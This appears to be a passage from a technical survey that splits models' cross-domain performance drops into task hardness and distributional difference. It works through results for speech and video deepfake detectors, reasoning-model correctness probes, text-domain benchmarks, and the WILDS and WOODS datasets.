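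Müller and colleagues trimmed leading and trailing silence from all their data, so this clue should not drive the results in their tables. They suspect that other shortcuts remain, which may be why distributional difference accounts for most of the gap. Trimming algorithms can also leave different amounts of silence. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) varied this amount, and EERs tended to fall as more silence remained.

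The difference gap cannot separate the effect of new artefacts in the fakes from that of new conditions in the genuine recordings, because retraining replaces both sets of recordings. *TwinD* (2026), which studies face-video detectors, splits the gap into a part from the real videos and a part from the fake ones. Each part is averaged over two orders, replacing the real videos first and replacing the fake ones first.

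### The case that newer fakes are harder

Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz (2025) read the evidence on newer deepfakes differently. In *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*, they reanalysed published results for a strong detector on nine sets of genuine speech and more than 160 sets of fakes from 2019 to 2024. Error rates were low for fakes from 2019 and 2021, modest for 2022 and much higher for 2024, with the worst results on conversational speech such as meetings and interviews. They argue that part of this error is permanent because, as synthesis improves, genuine and fake speech overlap and no detector can separate them perfectly.

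That may be right, but their data can't show it. They did not retrain the detector on the 2024 fakes, so every score is an S→T. Either fewer artefacts in the new fakes or plenty of artefacts of a new kind could explain a sharp rise in S→T.

Human performance is a separate measure of hardness. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested 271 participants on silent five-second videos, and they did poorly on the best fakes. Many current detectors also did poorly on modern fakes. But a fake that fools people may still carry patterns that a detector can learn, so we can't infer T→T performance from these results.

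There is some evidence of that kind for face video. In *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on a dataset from 2019 and tested them on fourteen others. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fake above a random genuine video (50% is guessing and 100% is perfect). One detector scored 98.0% on the 2019 data and 77.7% on DeepSpeak v2, from 2025. A model trained on DeepSpeak v2 did well on that dataset's test set, which suggests that much of the 20-point gap comes from distributional difference. The same model did poorly on several older datasets, so the newer fakes are not simply a harder version of the old ones.

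Yermakov and colleagues found the validation part of their 2019 dataset so similar to the training part that every run quickly reached its best validation score. These in-domain scores gave no indication of performance on other datasets, so the team built a validation set from other datasets instead.

### Whether larger models close the difference gap

Müller and colleagues argue that extra capacity may help with hard data but not with different data, and could even harm generalisation. The identity alone doesn't support this, because a difference gap describes one architecture after training on two particular datasets, and another architecture may have a smaller gap.

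Their own table gives some reason for doubt. On In-the-Wild, the difference gaps of the large pretrained detectors are 30.2 and 31.9 points, compared with 47.0 and 79.7 for the smaller ones. The pretrained detectors also have smaller difference gaps on 2021 LA and 2021 DF. Müller and colleagues acknowledge this and call pretraining promising. But the pretrained detectors are larger and were also trained on much more speech, so we can't tell from four models whether size or training data helped.

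Ge and colleagues provide a better comparison. They further trained pretrained speech networks of 95 million to 2.2 billion parameters, all on the same 74,000 hours of audio, about a quarter of it synthetic or otherwise processed. They then tested the networks on datasets not used in training. The table gives EERs for the versions with data augmentation.

| Network | Parameters | ADD 2023 | In-the-Wild | Deepfake-Eval-2024 |
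|---|---|---|---|---|
| W2V-Small | 95 million | 13.0 | 4.2 | 33.3 |
| W2V-Large | 317 million | 13.3 | 1.9 | 33.4 |
| MMS-300M | 317 million | 7.9 | 2.9 | 32.8 |
| HuBERT-XL | 964 million | 18.9 | 5.2 | 34.1 |
| MMS-1B | 965 million | 9.1 | 1.8 | 27.7 |
| XLS-R-1B | 965 million | 5.4 | 1.4 | 26.8 |
| XLS-R-2B | 2.2 billion | 4.7 | 1.2 | 27.8 |

Larger networks generally do better, but HuBERT-XL does worse than the smallest network on all three datasets. MMS-1B has a lower error than MMS-300M on two datasets and a higher error on the third. In the XLS-R family, going from one to two billion parameters changes each result by about a point or less, and some of that may be chance, since every network used the same single random seed.

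The model in the last row has an S→T of 1.2% on In-the-Wild, and T→T cannot be negative, so its difference gap is at most 1.2 points. A year earlier, the pretrained detectors of Müller and colleagues had gaps of 30 points or more on the same target. Most of the improvement probably comes from the training data. Ge and colleagues list three earlier detectors, with 319 to 340 million parameters, that had error rates of 6.7% to 7.8% on In-the-Wild. The networks of about that size in the table had error rates of 1.9% and 2.9%. The source here is also far broader than ASVspoof 2019, so much less of the target is new.

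By contrast, even the largest networks got more than a quarter wrong on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of real deepfakes from social media. These are again S→T scores, so they don't show how much of the remaining error is due to task hardness.

Other recent results suggest that data and training methods matter more than model size. *GLAD* (2026) cites an error rate of 30.4% on In-the-Wild for a detector built on Whisper Large, which has 1.55 billion parameters. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reports that a new training recipe and a different way of pooling the network's features cut the error of a 300-million-parameter detector by 62% relative to an earlier design with a similar encoder. *DeepFense* (2026) compares detectors on 13 test sets and finds that the choice of training dataset has a large effect, though no training dataset was best for all 13. It also finds that the classifier on top of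 the speech network makes little difference.

Size does help in at least one controlled comparison. *Measuring the Robustness of Audio Deepfake Detection under Real-World Corruption* (2025) describes detectors built from every size of Whisper with identical training settings, and the larger ones were consistently more accurate on corrupted audio. But noise and compression are milder changes than a switch to an unfamiliar generator.

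How many parameters to train is a separate choice, and the warning about harm has some support there. Yermakov and colleagues got their best results by adjusting 0.03% of the parameters of a large pretrained image network. When they trained all of the parameters, the network quickly overfit and did poorly on other datasets. Training only a final classifier also worked poorly, averaging 76.0% AUROC across the fourteen datasets, compared with 91.2% for their full method on the same network. A large network pretrained on broad data seems to help, as long as training on a narrow set of fakes doesn't overwrite what it learned.

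### Moving a correctness probe to harder problems

The same arithmetic works for probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict whether an intermediate answer in a model's written reasoning is correct. They divided the reasoning into chunks that each end in an answer, took the last-layer activations at the end of each chunk, and used another model to label the answer right or wrong. They trained only the probe and left the language model unchanged.

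They tested each probe on its own dataset and on others. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, MATH contains harder ones, AIME contains mathematics competition problems, and KnowLogic tests logical reasoning. The metric is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the probe scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Their cross-dataset table has no row for a probe trained on AIME, but it lists the difference between each score and that of a probe trained on the target dataset. The probe trained on GSM8K scores 0.69 on AIME, with a difference of −0.11, so the score for a probe trained and tested on AIME (T→T) is 0.80. The entries for the other two probes imply the same value.

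For the model R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the splits are:

| Shift | S→S | S→T | T→T | Performance gap | Hardness gap | Difference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K to AIME | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| MATH to AIME | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| KnowLogic to AIME | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.80 | −0.14 | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| GSM8K to KnowLogic | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
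| MATH to KnowLogic | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |

AIME problems are much harder than GSM8K problems for the language model. In the training data, 71% of its intermediate answers were correct on GSM8K and 35% on AIME. But the hardness gap from GSM8K to AIME is only 0.02, because the probe just has to tell right answers from wrong ones, and probes trained and tested on the same dataset do this about as well on AIME as on GSM8K. KnowLogic is the hard dataset for probes, with an in-domain AUC of 0.67. The GSM8K probe has a difference gap of 0.11 on both AIME and KnowLogic, so the larger drop on KnowLogic is due to hardness.

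The comparison between GSM8K and AIME meets some of the conditions for a fair split. The two training sets are nearly the same size, with 7,379 and 7,158 chunks, and the tuning procedure was the same. But the AIME probe was trained on problems from 1983 to 2024 and tested on problems from 2025, so its T→T result may partly reflect the gap in years.

The AIME test set is also very small, with 30 problems and 323 chunks. Based on the AIME probe's published accuracy, precision and recall, only about 38 chunks contained a correct answer. With so few, a standard formula puts the 95% margin on an AUC of 0.80 at roughly ±0.09, and the true margin is wider because chunks from the same problem resemble each other. The hardness gap, measured at 0.02, could therefore easily be negative. The difference gap of 0.11 is somewhat safer because it compares two probes on the same chunks, so part of the error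 cancels.

The other language models in the paper's appendix are unsuitable for this calculation because their cross-dataset tables repeat the 8-billion-parameter model's in-domain scores almost exactly. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, these tables imply a T→T of about 0.80 on AIME, but Zhang and colleagues report more than 0.9 elsewhere.

AUC measures only how well a probe ranks answers, and the gap splits differently when measured by calibration. The expected calibration error measures how far a probe's stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies, so lower is better. The KnowLogic probe has an error of 0.07 on its own data and 0.31 on AIME, where the AIME probe has an error of 0.10. Of the 0.24 gap, 0.03 comes from hardness and 0.21 from difference, although the same probe has no difference gap on AIME by AUC. It ranks the answers well but assigns them the wrong probabilities. This matters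 in practice because Zhang and colleagues also use a probe to stop a model's reasoning once the probability of a correct answer passes a fixed threshold. On MATH, with a probe trained on MATH, a threshold of 0.85 cut the generated text by about 24% with almost no loss of accuracy. With a badly calibrated probe, the same threshold could stop the reasoning at a wrong answer.

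## Results for language tasks: source drop and target drop

In the speech results, distributional difference accounted for almost all of the gap on unfamiliar datasets. But Calderon and colleagues ran a much larger study on text, with more than 14,000 domain shifts, and concluded that large drops in score often occur because the new domain is harder. Part of their evidence is a correlation between the performance gap and the hardness gap. Some correlation is built in, since the hardness gap is a component of the performance gap. For at least one task their conclusion still holds despite this, but it explains why some shifts cause larger drops than others, not why scores drop on average.

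### Seven tasks and two kinds of model

The benchmark covers seven tasks, each with several domains. The tasks include sentiment analysis, natural language inference and question generation, in which a model writes a question about a passage. Calderon and colleagues criticise earlier work for relying on test sets built to be difficult and for measuring only the source drop (the performance gap) and not the target drop (the difference gap).

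The theorem in their Appendix A gives the two-part identity with the sign reversed, as TD = IDD − SD, where IDD is the in-domain difference, or hardness gap. It should read TD = SD − IDD. For the shift from A to B in their thought experiment, the printed version gives −5 instead of 5.

The 21 models are either fine-tuned or few-shot. Fine-tuned models continue their training on labelled examples of the task, as in the retraining procedure described earlier. Few-shot models are large language models whose prompt contains a few solved examples, called demonstrations, and their parameters don't change. For few-shot models, the "training domain" is the domain of the demonstrations, so S→T is the score on questions from T with demonstrations from S, and T→T is the score on questions from T with demonstrations from T.

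For a few-shot model, the difference gap measures the benefit of swapping only a few demonstrations, whereas for a fine-tuned model it measures the benefit of swapping the whole labelled training set. A language model's pretraining data may also include plenty of text from the target domain, in which case the domain is not new to the model.

### Four sign patterns

The performance gap and the difference gap can each be positive or negative, which gives four patterns:

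| Performance gap | Difference gap | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | The score drops, and training on the target would recover some of the loss |
| Positive | Negative | The score drops, but a model trained on the target would do even worse |
| Negative | Positive | The score rises, but a model trained on the target would do better still |
| Negative | Negative | The score rises, and a model trained on the target would do worse |

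The patterns are related because the hardness gap changes sign when source and target are swapped. Suppose a sentiment classifier trained and tested on hotel reviews scores 90, and one trained and tested on film reviews scores 80. The hotel-trained classifier scores 77 on film reviews, and the film-trained classifier scores 86 on hotel reviews.

| Shift | Performance gap | Hardness gap | Difference gap |
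|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels to films | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Films to hotels | −6 | −10 | 4 |
| Sum | 7 | 0 | 7 |

For any pair of domains, the two performance gaps have the same sum as the two difference gaps. If training on the target helps in both directions, at least one of the performance gaps must therefore be positive. So if a benchmark tests every shift in both directions and training on the target always helps, a rising score can hide a loss in at most half of the shifts. The share approaches half when domains vary a lot in hardness and the difference gaps are small.

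*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tests two sizes of the language model Qwen3 under several kinds of shift. Accuracy did not drop for either size when the class frequencies changed, because the test set, a collection of news articles called AG News, was easier than the average in-distribution test set. The new frequencies might still have lowered accuracy by a few points, which one could check by testing the same model on AG News with the original frequencies.

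### Why the average hardness gap is zero

The cancellation in the hotel and film example extends to any number of domains. Let a_i be the in-domain score on domain i. With n domains there are n(n − 1) shifts, and each a_i appears n − 1 times with a plus sign, when i is the source, and n − 1 times with a minus sign, when i is the target. The average hardness gap is therefore

$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}(a_i-a_j)=0$$

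This holds for each model, so it also holds for any pool of models. The average performance gap therefore equals the average difference gap. If scores on such a benchmark drop by 4 points on average, the average difference gap is also 4 points, however much the domains vary in hardness. Harder domains can only explain why the drop is larger for some shifts than for others.

Challenge sets break this balance because researchers build them to be difficult and use them only as targets. Suppose three ordinary domains have in-domain scores of 90, 85 and 80, and a model trained on examples similar to those in a challenge set would score 65 on it. The hardness gaps from the three domains to the challenge set are then 25, 20 and 15 points, an average of 20. The reverse shifts would cancel this average, but nobody trains on the challenge set and tests on the ordinary domains. If the average performance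 gap on the challenge set were 24 points, only 4 of those points would come from distributional difference.

*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2024) reports significant gaps in performance on CheckLists, which are batteries of small tests for particular skills, and on contrast sets, whose examples are small edits of ordinary test examples that usually change the correct answer. These gaps are real, but without a T→T score we can't tell how much of them better-matched training data would close.

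Leaving out some shifts also skews the average hardness gap. If a researcher reports only the shifts with the largest drops, many of them will have unusually hard targets, so the average will usually be positive.

### Why the target drop varies less

The source drop and target drop have the same average on a full benchmark, but one can vary much more than the other. For question generation, the standard deviation across shifts is 2.29 points for the source drop and 0.46 points for the target drop.

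To see where this comes from, note that S→S and T→T have the same variance over all shifts, because both run through the same list of in-domain scores equally often. When we expand the variances of the two drops, these terms cancel:

$$\text{Var}(\text{source drop})-\text{Var}(\text{target drop}) = 2\big[\text{Cov}(S\to T,\,T\to T)-\text{Cov}(S\to T,\,S\to S)\big]$$

The target drop varies less than the source drop whenever cross-domain scores follow the target's in-domain score more closely than the source's. In question generation, if the two standard deviations describe a full set of shifts in both directions, they imply a correlation above 0.9 between S→T and T→T, whatever the number of domains. The score therefore depended largely on the domain of the test passages and little on that of the training passages.

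A low correlation between S→T and S→S is less informative than it looks. Suppose every S→T score equalled the target's in-domain score minus a constant. For a single model and n domains, the correlation with S→S would be −1/(n − 1), or −0.2 with six domains, because the domains left as targets for a high-scoring source have lower scores on average. Pooling weak and strong models raises the correlation, since a strong model tends to score highly on every domain.

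Because the target drop has a smaller spread, someone who can measure only one shift will usually estimate the average drop over the benchmark more accurately with it than with the source drop. In question generation, the target drop's typical error is about a fifth of the source drop's.

### How much of the correlation is arithmetic

Calderon and colleagues conclude that a large source drop is often due to a harder target rather than a robustness problem. In question generation, a linear fit on the hardness gap accounts for 96% of the variance in the source drop (R² = 0.96).

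That sounds like overwhelming evidence, but the source drop contains the hardness gap. Fitting a straight line to the source drop using the hardness gap removes the hardness gap completely, so whatever the line can't explain must come from the target drop. Fitting the target drop with the hardness gap leaves exactly the same residuals. Equating the two residual variances gives

$$R^2_{\text{source drop}} = 1-\big(1-R^2_{\text{target drop}}\big)\times\frac{\text{Var}(\text{target drop})}{\text{Var}(\text{source drop})}$$

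where both R² values come from fits on the hardness gap. Now suppose that the target drop has no relation at all to hardness, so its R² is zero. For question generation, the formula gives

$$1-\frac{0.46^2}{2.29^2} = 1-\frac{0.21}{5.24} = 0.96$$

Calderon and colleagues found this value. It is also the lowest value possible with these two standard deviations, so the correlation adds almost no information beyond them.

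Even when hardness and difference are unrelated, R² can be anywhere between zero and one, depending on which part varies more:

| Standard deviation of hardness gap | Standard deviation of difference gap | R² if the parts are uncorrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2.24 | 0.46 | 0.96 |

An R² of 0.5 would therefore be weak evidence that hardness dominates, since two unrelated parts that vary equally produce it automatically. The value of 0.96 is more interesting because it requires hardness to vary about five times as much as difference. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee this, and on the unfamiliar speech datasets difference varied far more than hardness.

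The claim about large drops is right for question generation. If a shift's source drop is 5 points above the average, about 4.8 of those points come from task hardness, by the best straight-line estimate.

The R² of 0.96 does not measure the size of the average drop. Adding 10 points to every target drop would also add 10 to every source drop, without changing any of the standard deviations or correlations. R² would still be 0.96, even though training on the target would recover about 10 more points in every shift. Arguing that a robustness problem is small therefore requires the average target drop.

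Noise in the scores can also distort the correlation. An S→S score that is too high by chance raises both the source drop and the hardness gap, so they look more closely related. Errors in T→T move the hardness gap and the target drop in opposite directions, which pushes their correlation towards negative values. These effects should be small with large test sets and several training runs, but if a model is poorly tuned for one domain, its T→T score affects the results for every shift into that domain.

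A domain can also count as harder because of how generated text is scored. Automatic scores often depend on how closely the text resembles a reference written by a person. If people ask more varied questions about one kind of passage, a good question about it may match its reference less well. The domain then gets a low in-domain score and counts as hard, even though the model's questions may be no worse.

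### How domain divergence relates to each drop

A divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. Researchers would like to use divergences to predict drops before they have target labels. One simple divergence is the total variation distance δ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the source S and the target T assign to the same event. A classifier's error is the probability of one such event, a wrong answer, so the performance gap, which is the change in a fixed classifier's error from S to T, is at most δ.

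The other two gaps involve two models. Assume that f_S and f_T have the lowest possible error on their own distributions for this architecture. Then f_T makes no more errors on T than f_S does, and f_S makes at most δ more errors on T than on S:

$$L_T(f_T)\le L_T(f_S)\le L_S(f_S)+\delta$$

The hardness gap is therefore at most δ and, by the same argument with source and target exchanged, at least −δ. The difference gap is the performance gap minus the hardness gap, so it lies between 0 and 2δ. These bounds are rarely useful as predictions, since two collections of text have little literal overlap and an estimate of δ can be close to 1. But they show that none of these gaps can be large for well-trained models when the distributions are similar.

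Distance can't tell us which of two domains is harder. The distance from hotels to films is the same as the distance from films to hotels, whereas the hardness gap has opposite signs. Over all shifts, these opposite signs cancel, so the covariance between any symmetric divergence and the hardness gap is exactly zero. The divergence therefore has the same covariance with both drops. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

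$$r(\text{divergence, source drop}) = r(\text{divergence, target drop})\times\frac{\text{SD}(\text{target drop})}{\text{SD}(\text{source drop})}$$

Here r is the correlation and SD is the standard deviation. For question generation, the last factor is 0.46/2.29, or about 0.2, so a divergence that correlates at 0.8 with the target drop would correlate at only 0.16 with the source drop. A symmetric divergence that predicts the source drop badly may therefore still be a good measure of distributional difference. An asymmetric divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, can also be related to hardness.

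A large measured distance between datasets doesn't prove that distributional difference caused a poor score. Sengupta, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA*, studied questions whose answers are passages copied from a text. They report that datasets from specialised domains are quantitatively very different from general ones and that current language models struggle with them. Much of the drop could still come from hardness, because specialised texts may be difficult even for a model trained on them.

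### Fine-tuned and prompted models

Calderon and colleagues found drops in both fine-tuned and few-shot models. Fine-tuned models did best in-domain, but few-shot models often did better across domains, which Calderon and colleagues interpret as greater robustness.

When the few-shot model scores lower than the fine-tuned model with target data but higher without it, its difference gap must be smaller. For example, if the fine-tuned model has a T→T of 90 and an S→T of 80, and the few-shot model has 84 and 82, their difference gaps are 10 and 2. The gaps differ by 8 points, of which 6 come from the few-shot model's lower score with target data and 2 from its higher score without it. A user with no target labels benefits from the 2 points, but the other 6 mean only that the few-shot model has less to gain from target examples.

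A score without any demonstrations would make this clearer. Write 0→T for it. Then

$$\underbrace{(T\to T)-(S\to T)}_{\text{difference gap}} = \big[(T\to T)-(0\to T)\big]-\big[(S\to T)-(0\to T)\big]$$

The first bracket is the benefit of demonstrations from the target, and the second is the benefit of demonstrations from the source. A difference gap near zero could mean that both sets of demonstrations help equally or that neither has an effect. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (2026) finds that demonstrations from another domain can help, and do so more often once the prompt has enough of them. So the amount of source data matters for prompting as well as for fine-tuning, and a result based on a few demonstrations may not hold for a prompt with more.

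### Model size and newer language models

A larger model can score higher in every setting without becoming more robust. If S→S, S→T and T→T all rise by 10 points, none of the three gaps changes. A paper that makes claims about model size therefore needs to specify whether the cross-domain score rose or the gap shrank.

*SHIFT-JEV* reports recent cross-domain scores for versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning with a correction to their stated probabilities. Its test sets include Banking77, where the model assigns a bank customer's message to one of many intents, and MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

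| Accuracy under domain shift (%) | 0.6 billion, original | 0.6 billion, fine-tuned | 4 billion, original | 4 billion, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 | 18.4 | 19.2 | 55.4 | 56.3 |
| MMLU | 43.4 | 46.5 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The larger model did far better on both, and fine-tuning added 3 points at most. Each test used 500 examples, so gains of a point or less could be due to chance. Averaged over all shifts, fine-tuning raised the small model's accuracy from 57.5% to 64.2% but left the larger one at about 80%. These are S→T scores, so the low accuracy on Banking77 could come from the large number of options, which would make the task hard for any model, or from unfamiliar banking terms.

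Fine-tuning improved calibration much more than accuracy, which showed no apparent gain for the larger model. The average expected calibration error under shift fell from 0.289 to 0.087 for the small model and from 0.182 to 0.078 for the larger one. The error was still between 0.08 and 0.17 under domain shift, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 on in-distribution data.

Gupta and colleagues, however, conclude that scaling alone does not make models robust enough, though their evidence includes tests designed to be difficult. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compare results on unfamiliar question-answering datasets with the models' specific known failures. They challenge the assumption that such datasets reveal the failures that would matter in deployment. A model can rely on a shortcut and still show a small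 performance gap if the shortcut also works on the target.

Verkijk, Vossen and Sommerauer (2025), in *Language Models Lack Temporal Generalization and Bigger is Not Better*, tested how well models detect mentions of events in Early Modern Dutch archives. They fine-tuned six pretrained networks on 15 divisions of the data with five random seeds each, 450 models in total. To provide an upper bound, they also pretrained another network on text from the target domain and fine-tuned it in the same way. This is a more demanding comparison than T→T with an ordinary pretrained network. If pretraining on the archives raises the score, some of the apparent hardness of old Dutch was due to a lack of old Dutch in the pretraining data.

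## Choosing the reference model that defines hardness

Researchers judge how hard a target is by the score that one network, the reference model, gets on it. How hard any target looks, including the Early Modern Dutch archives, therefore depends on which network they choose.

The hardness gap, S→S minus r, and the difference gap, r minus S→T, add up to the full generalisation gap whatever score r the reference model gets. The closer r is to S→T, the more of the gap counts as hardness and the less as difference. So far r has been T→T, the score of the same architecture trained on the target alone. It could also come from a model trained on source and target together or, in theory, from the best possible predictor.

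### What each comparison holds fixed

In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) had to choose references for ten datasets with realistic shifts, such as tissue slides from a new hospital. They point out that comparing S→S with S→T can't isolate the effect of a shift if the target is also harder. In one dataset, a detector trained on photographs of European wheat fields has to find each head of wheat in photographs of North American fields, and this is harder where the wheat is densely planted.

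The table shows the main comparisons. M→T is a model's score on the target after training on a mixture of source and target.

| Score compared with S→T | Name in WILDS | Held fixed | Target labels needed for training | Resulting gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S→S | Train-to-train | The model | None | Performance gap |
| T→T | Test-to-test | The test data | As many as the source training set has | Difference gap |
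| M→T | Mixed-to-test | The test data | Fewer | Difference gap, mixed reference |

Koh and colleagues did not use T→T for any dataset, because most of their labelled data is in the source training sets. For M→T they moved part of the target test set into the training set, replacing some source examples to keep the training set about the same size. The mixed model has to fit both distributions, so it may score lower on the target than a model that specialises in it.

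Their ten gaps are below. Scores are percentages, except for the wealth task, where they are correlations.

| Dataset | Task and shift | Comparison | Reference score | S→T | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RxRx1 | Cell images, new batches | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| GlobalWheat | Wheat heads, new regions | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| FMoW | Land use, later years, worst region | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
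| PovertyMap | Wealth, new countries | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| iWildCam | Animals, new cameras | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumours, new hospital | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| Py150 | Code completion, new repositories | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments, worst group | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| Amazon | Review ratings, 10th-percentile user | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
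| OGB-MolPCBA | Molecules, new structures | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |

In the last column, the mixed-to-test gaps are difference gaps, while the train-to-train gaps are performance gaps and still include any hardness. Koh and colleagues accept this for iWildCam and Py150 because they divided hundreds of cameras and thousands of repositories at random, so the two sides should be about equally hard. That argument is much weaker for Camelyon17, which has only five hospitals. Scores on Camelyon17 also had standard deviations of 5 to 6 points between training runs.

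In the "average" comparisons, the gap is between a model's average score and its score on a group it serves badly. Some of that gap would appear even if all groups were equally hard and equally familiar. If every Amazon user had 100 test reviews and a true accuracy of 71.9%, chance alone would put the 10th-percentile user at about 66%, which accounts for about 6 of the 18 points in the gap.

Koh and colleagues conclude from the mixed-to-test results that low target scores are not due to intrinsically harder test sets. The gaps show that the source-trained models did worse on the target than their architecture can, but not that the target is as easy as the source. To show that, one would have to compare the mixed model's scores on source and target.

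### A gain that depends on knowing the target

The choice between T→T and M→T can change the sign of the hardness gap. Spurious-Fourier, an artificial dataset in the time-series benchmark *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), illustrates this. Each signal combines a slow wave (2 or 4 Hz) with a fast one (7 or 9 Hz), and a classifier assigns it one of two labels. The fast wave indicates the correct label 75% of the time in every domain. The slow wave does so 80% of the time in one source domain and 90% in the other, or 85% on average, but only 10% of the time in the target.

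A model trained on the source follows the slow wave, which is right 85% of the time there, rather than the fast wave, which is right 75% of the time. It scores 85% on the source and 10% on the target. A model trained only on the target learns to predict the opposite of what the slow wave indicates, and scores 90% there. Across all three domains in equal parts, the slow wave is right only 60% of the time, so a model trained on that mix follows the fast wave and scores 75% in every domain.

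| Reference | Score r | Performance gap | Hardness gap | Difference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-trained, on source (S→S) | 85 | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Target-trained (T→T) | 90 | 75 | −5 | 80 |
| Mixed (M→T) | 75 | 75 | 10 | 65 |

Judged by the first two references, a better model could gain 75 or 80 points on the target, but only if it had already learned that the slow wave reverses there. A rule that works whichever way the slow wave points can use only the fast wave, so it can gain at most 65 points. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues write that a model could never reach 85% on the target. That is true of such a rule, but a model trained on the target could reach 85%.

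The measurements match the theory. The mixed model scored 74.5% on the target and the source-trained model scored 9.8%, a gap of 64.7 points. The same network scored 100% on a version with only the fast wave and no label noise, so the mixed model's errors come from label noise, not from failing to distinguish the frequencies.

Even the 65 points are an upper bound, not a prediction. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues tried nine training methods, most of them designed for shifts like this one. When they used source data to choose which version of the model to keep, all nine methods scored about 10% on the target. The best method reached 63.7% when they used labelled target data instead.

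The mixed reference's result also depends on w, the share of target signals in its training set. The slow wave gives the right answer for a fraction 0.85 − 0.75w of that set. The fast wave is the better predictor only while this fraction is between 25% and 75%, which requires w to be between about 13% and 80%. Below that range, the mixed model follows the slow wave and gets 10% on the target, so the whole gap counts as hardness. Above it, the model follows the reversed slow wave and gets 90%, the same as the target-trained model.

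The correction works here partly because a signal doesn't show which domain it came from. If tissue slides from two hospitals differed in colour, a large network could learn a separate rule for each hospital. Its mixed score would then approach T→T, and the correction would disappear.

### The mixed reference on sleep recordings

Gagnon-Audet and colleagues also publish mixed scores for real data. One dataset, CAP, has brain recordings from five machines, and the task is to identify the sleep stage in each 30-second piece. The source-trained model learns from four machines' recordings, and the mixed model learns from all five.

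| Target machine | M→T | S→T | Difference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78.3 | 68.9 | 9.3 |
| B | 78.1 | 62.0 | 16.2 |
| C | 63.4 | 40.1 | 23.3 |
| D | 78.7 | 73.1 | 5.6 |
| E | 77.1 | 70.1 | 7.0 |

Machine C is both harder and more different than the other four machines. The mixed model trained on all five but scores about 15 points lower on C than on the others, and the source-trained model scores another 23 points lower. The hardness need not come from the machine, because its five participants were also older, with an average age of 73 compared with 26 to 37 for the other machines. But age alone probably explains little, since the mixed model scored 72.4% on people aged 60 to 80 in a second sleep dataset, less than 2 points below the younger groups.

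The difference gaps may be somewhat too large, because the mixed model trained on more data. Unlike Koh and colleagues, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues added the fifth machine without removing anything. With machine A as the target, this raised the total from 27,621 recordings to 40,390, including those later set aside for validation.

### Too little target data, or a shortcut in it

A small target training set makes the target look hard, as in the CIFAR-10.2 example. Suppose that source and target are equally hard, and that after n training examples a model's accuracy on its own distribution is

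$$\text{accuracy}(n) = 95-\frac{1000}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Suppose S→S and T→T scores both follow the curve 95 − 1000/√n, where n is the number of training examples. With 40,000 source examples and 2,500 target examples, S→S is 90 and T→T is 75, so the target seems 15 points harder only because its training set is smaller. Training sets of equal size would remove this error. But if the target's inputs were more varied, its curve might be 95 − 1500/√n. With 10,000 examples on each side, S→S would then be 85 and T→T would be 80, and the 5 points of apparent hardness would shrink as both training sets grew.

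A learning curve can show whether the target seems hard partly because the reference model had too little training data. The developer trains the model on, say, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 target examples and plots the scores. If the curve is still rising steeply at the end, some of the hardness comes from a lack of data. If it has levelled off below the source's curve, that is better evidence of a limit on target performance, at least for that architecture.

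Extrapolating from a few points is risky. Scores of 75 at 2,500 examples and 85 at 10,000 fit the formula above, which has a ceiling of 95, but they fit a curve that improves with 1/n equally well, and that curve has a ceiling of only 88.3. A third score at 40,000 examples would help to distinguish the two, since the first gives 90 and the second gives 87.5.

A shortcut that exists only in the target has the opposite effect. Suppose a model trained on scans from one hospital scores 80 there and 70 at a second hospital, where staff put a small mark on the scans of patients already under treatment. A model trained at the second hospital can learn to look for the mark.

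| Second hospital's scans | S→S | S→T | T→T | Hardness gap | Difference gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark removed | 80 | 70 | 75 | 5 | 5 |
| Mark present | 80 | 70 | 95 | −15 | 25 |

With the mark, the second hospital looks easier than the first, and retraining seems to add 25 points. A mixed reference may not fix this. It worked in Spurious-Fourier because the slow wave had opposite meanings in the two places, so a model that relied on it lost accuracy in one of them. The mark doesn't occur at the first hospital, so a mixed model can use it without losing accuracy there.

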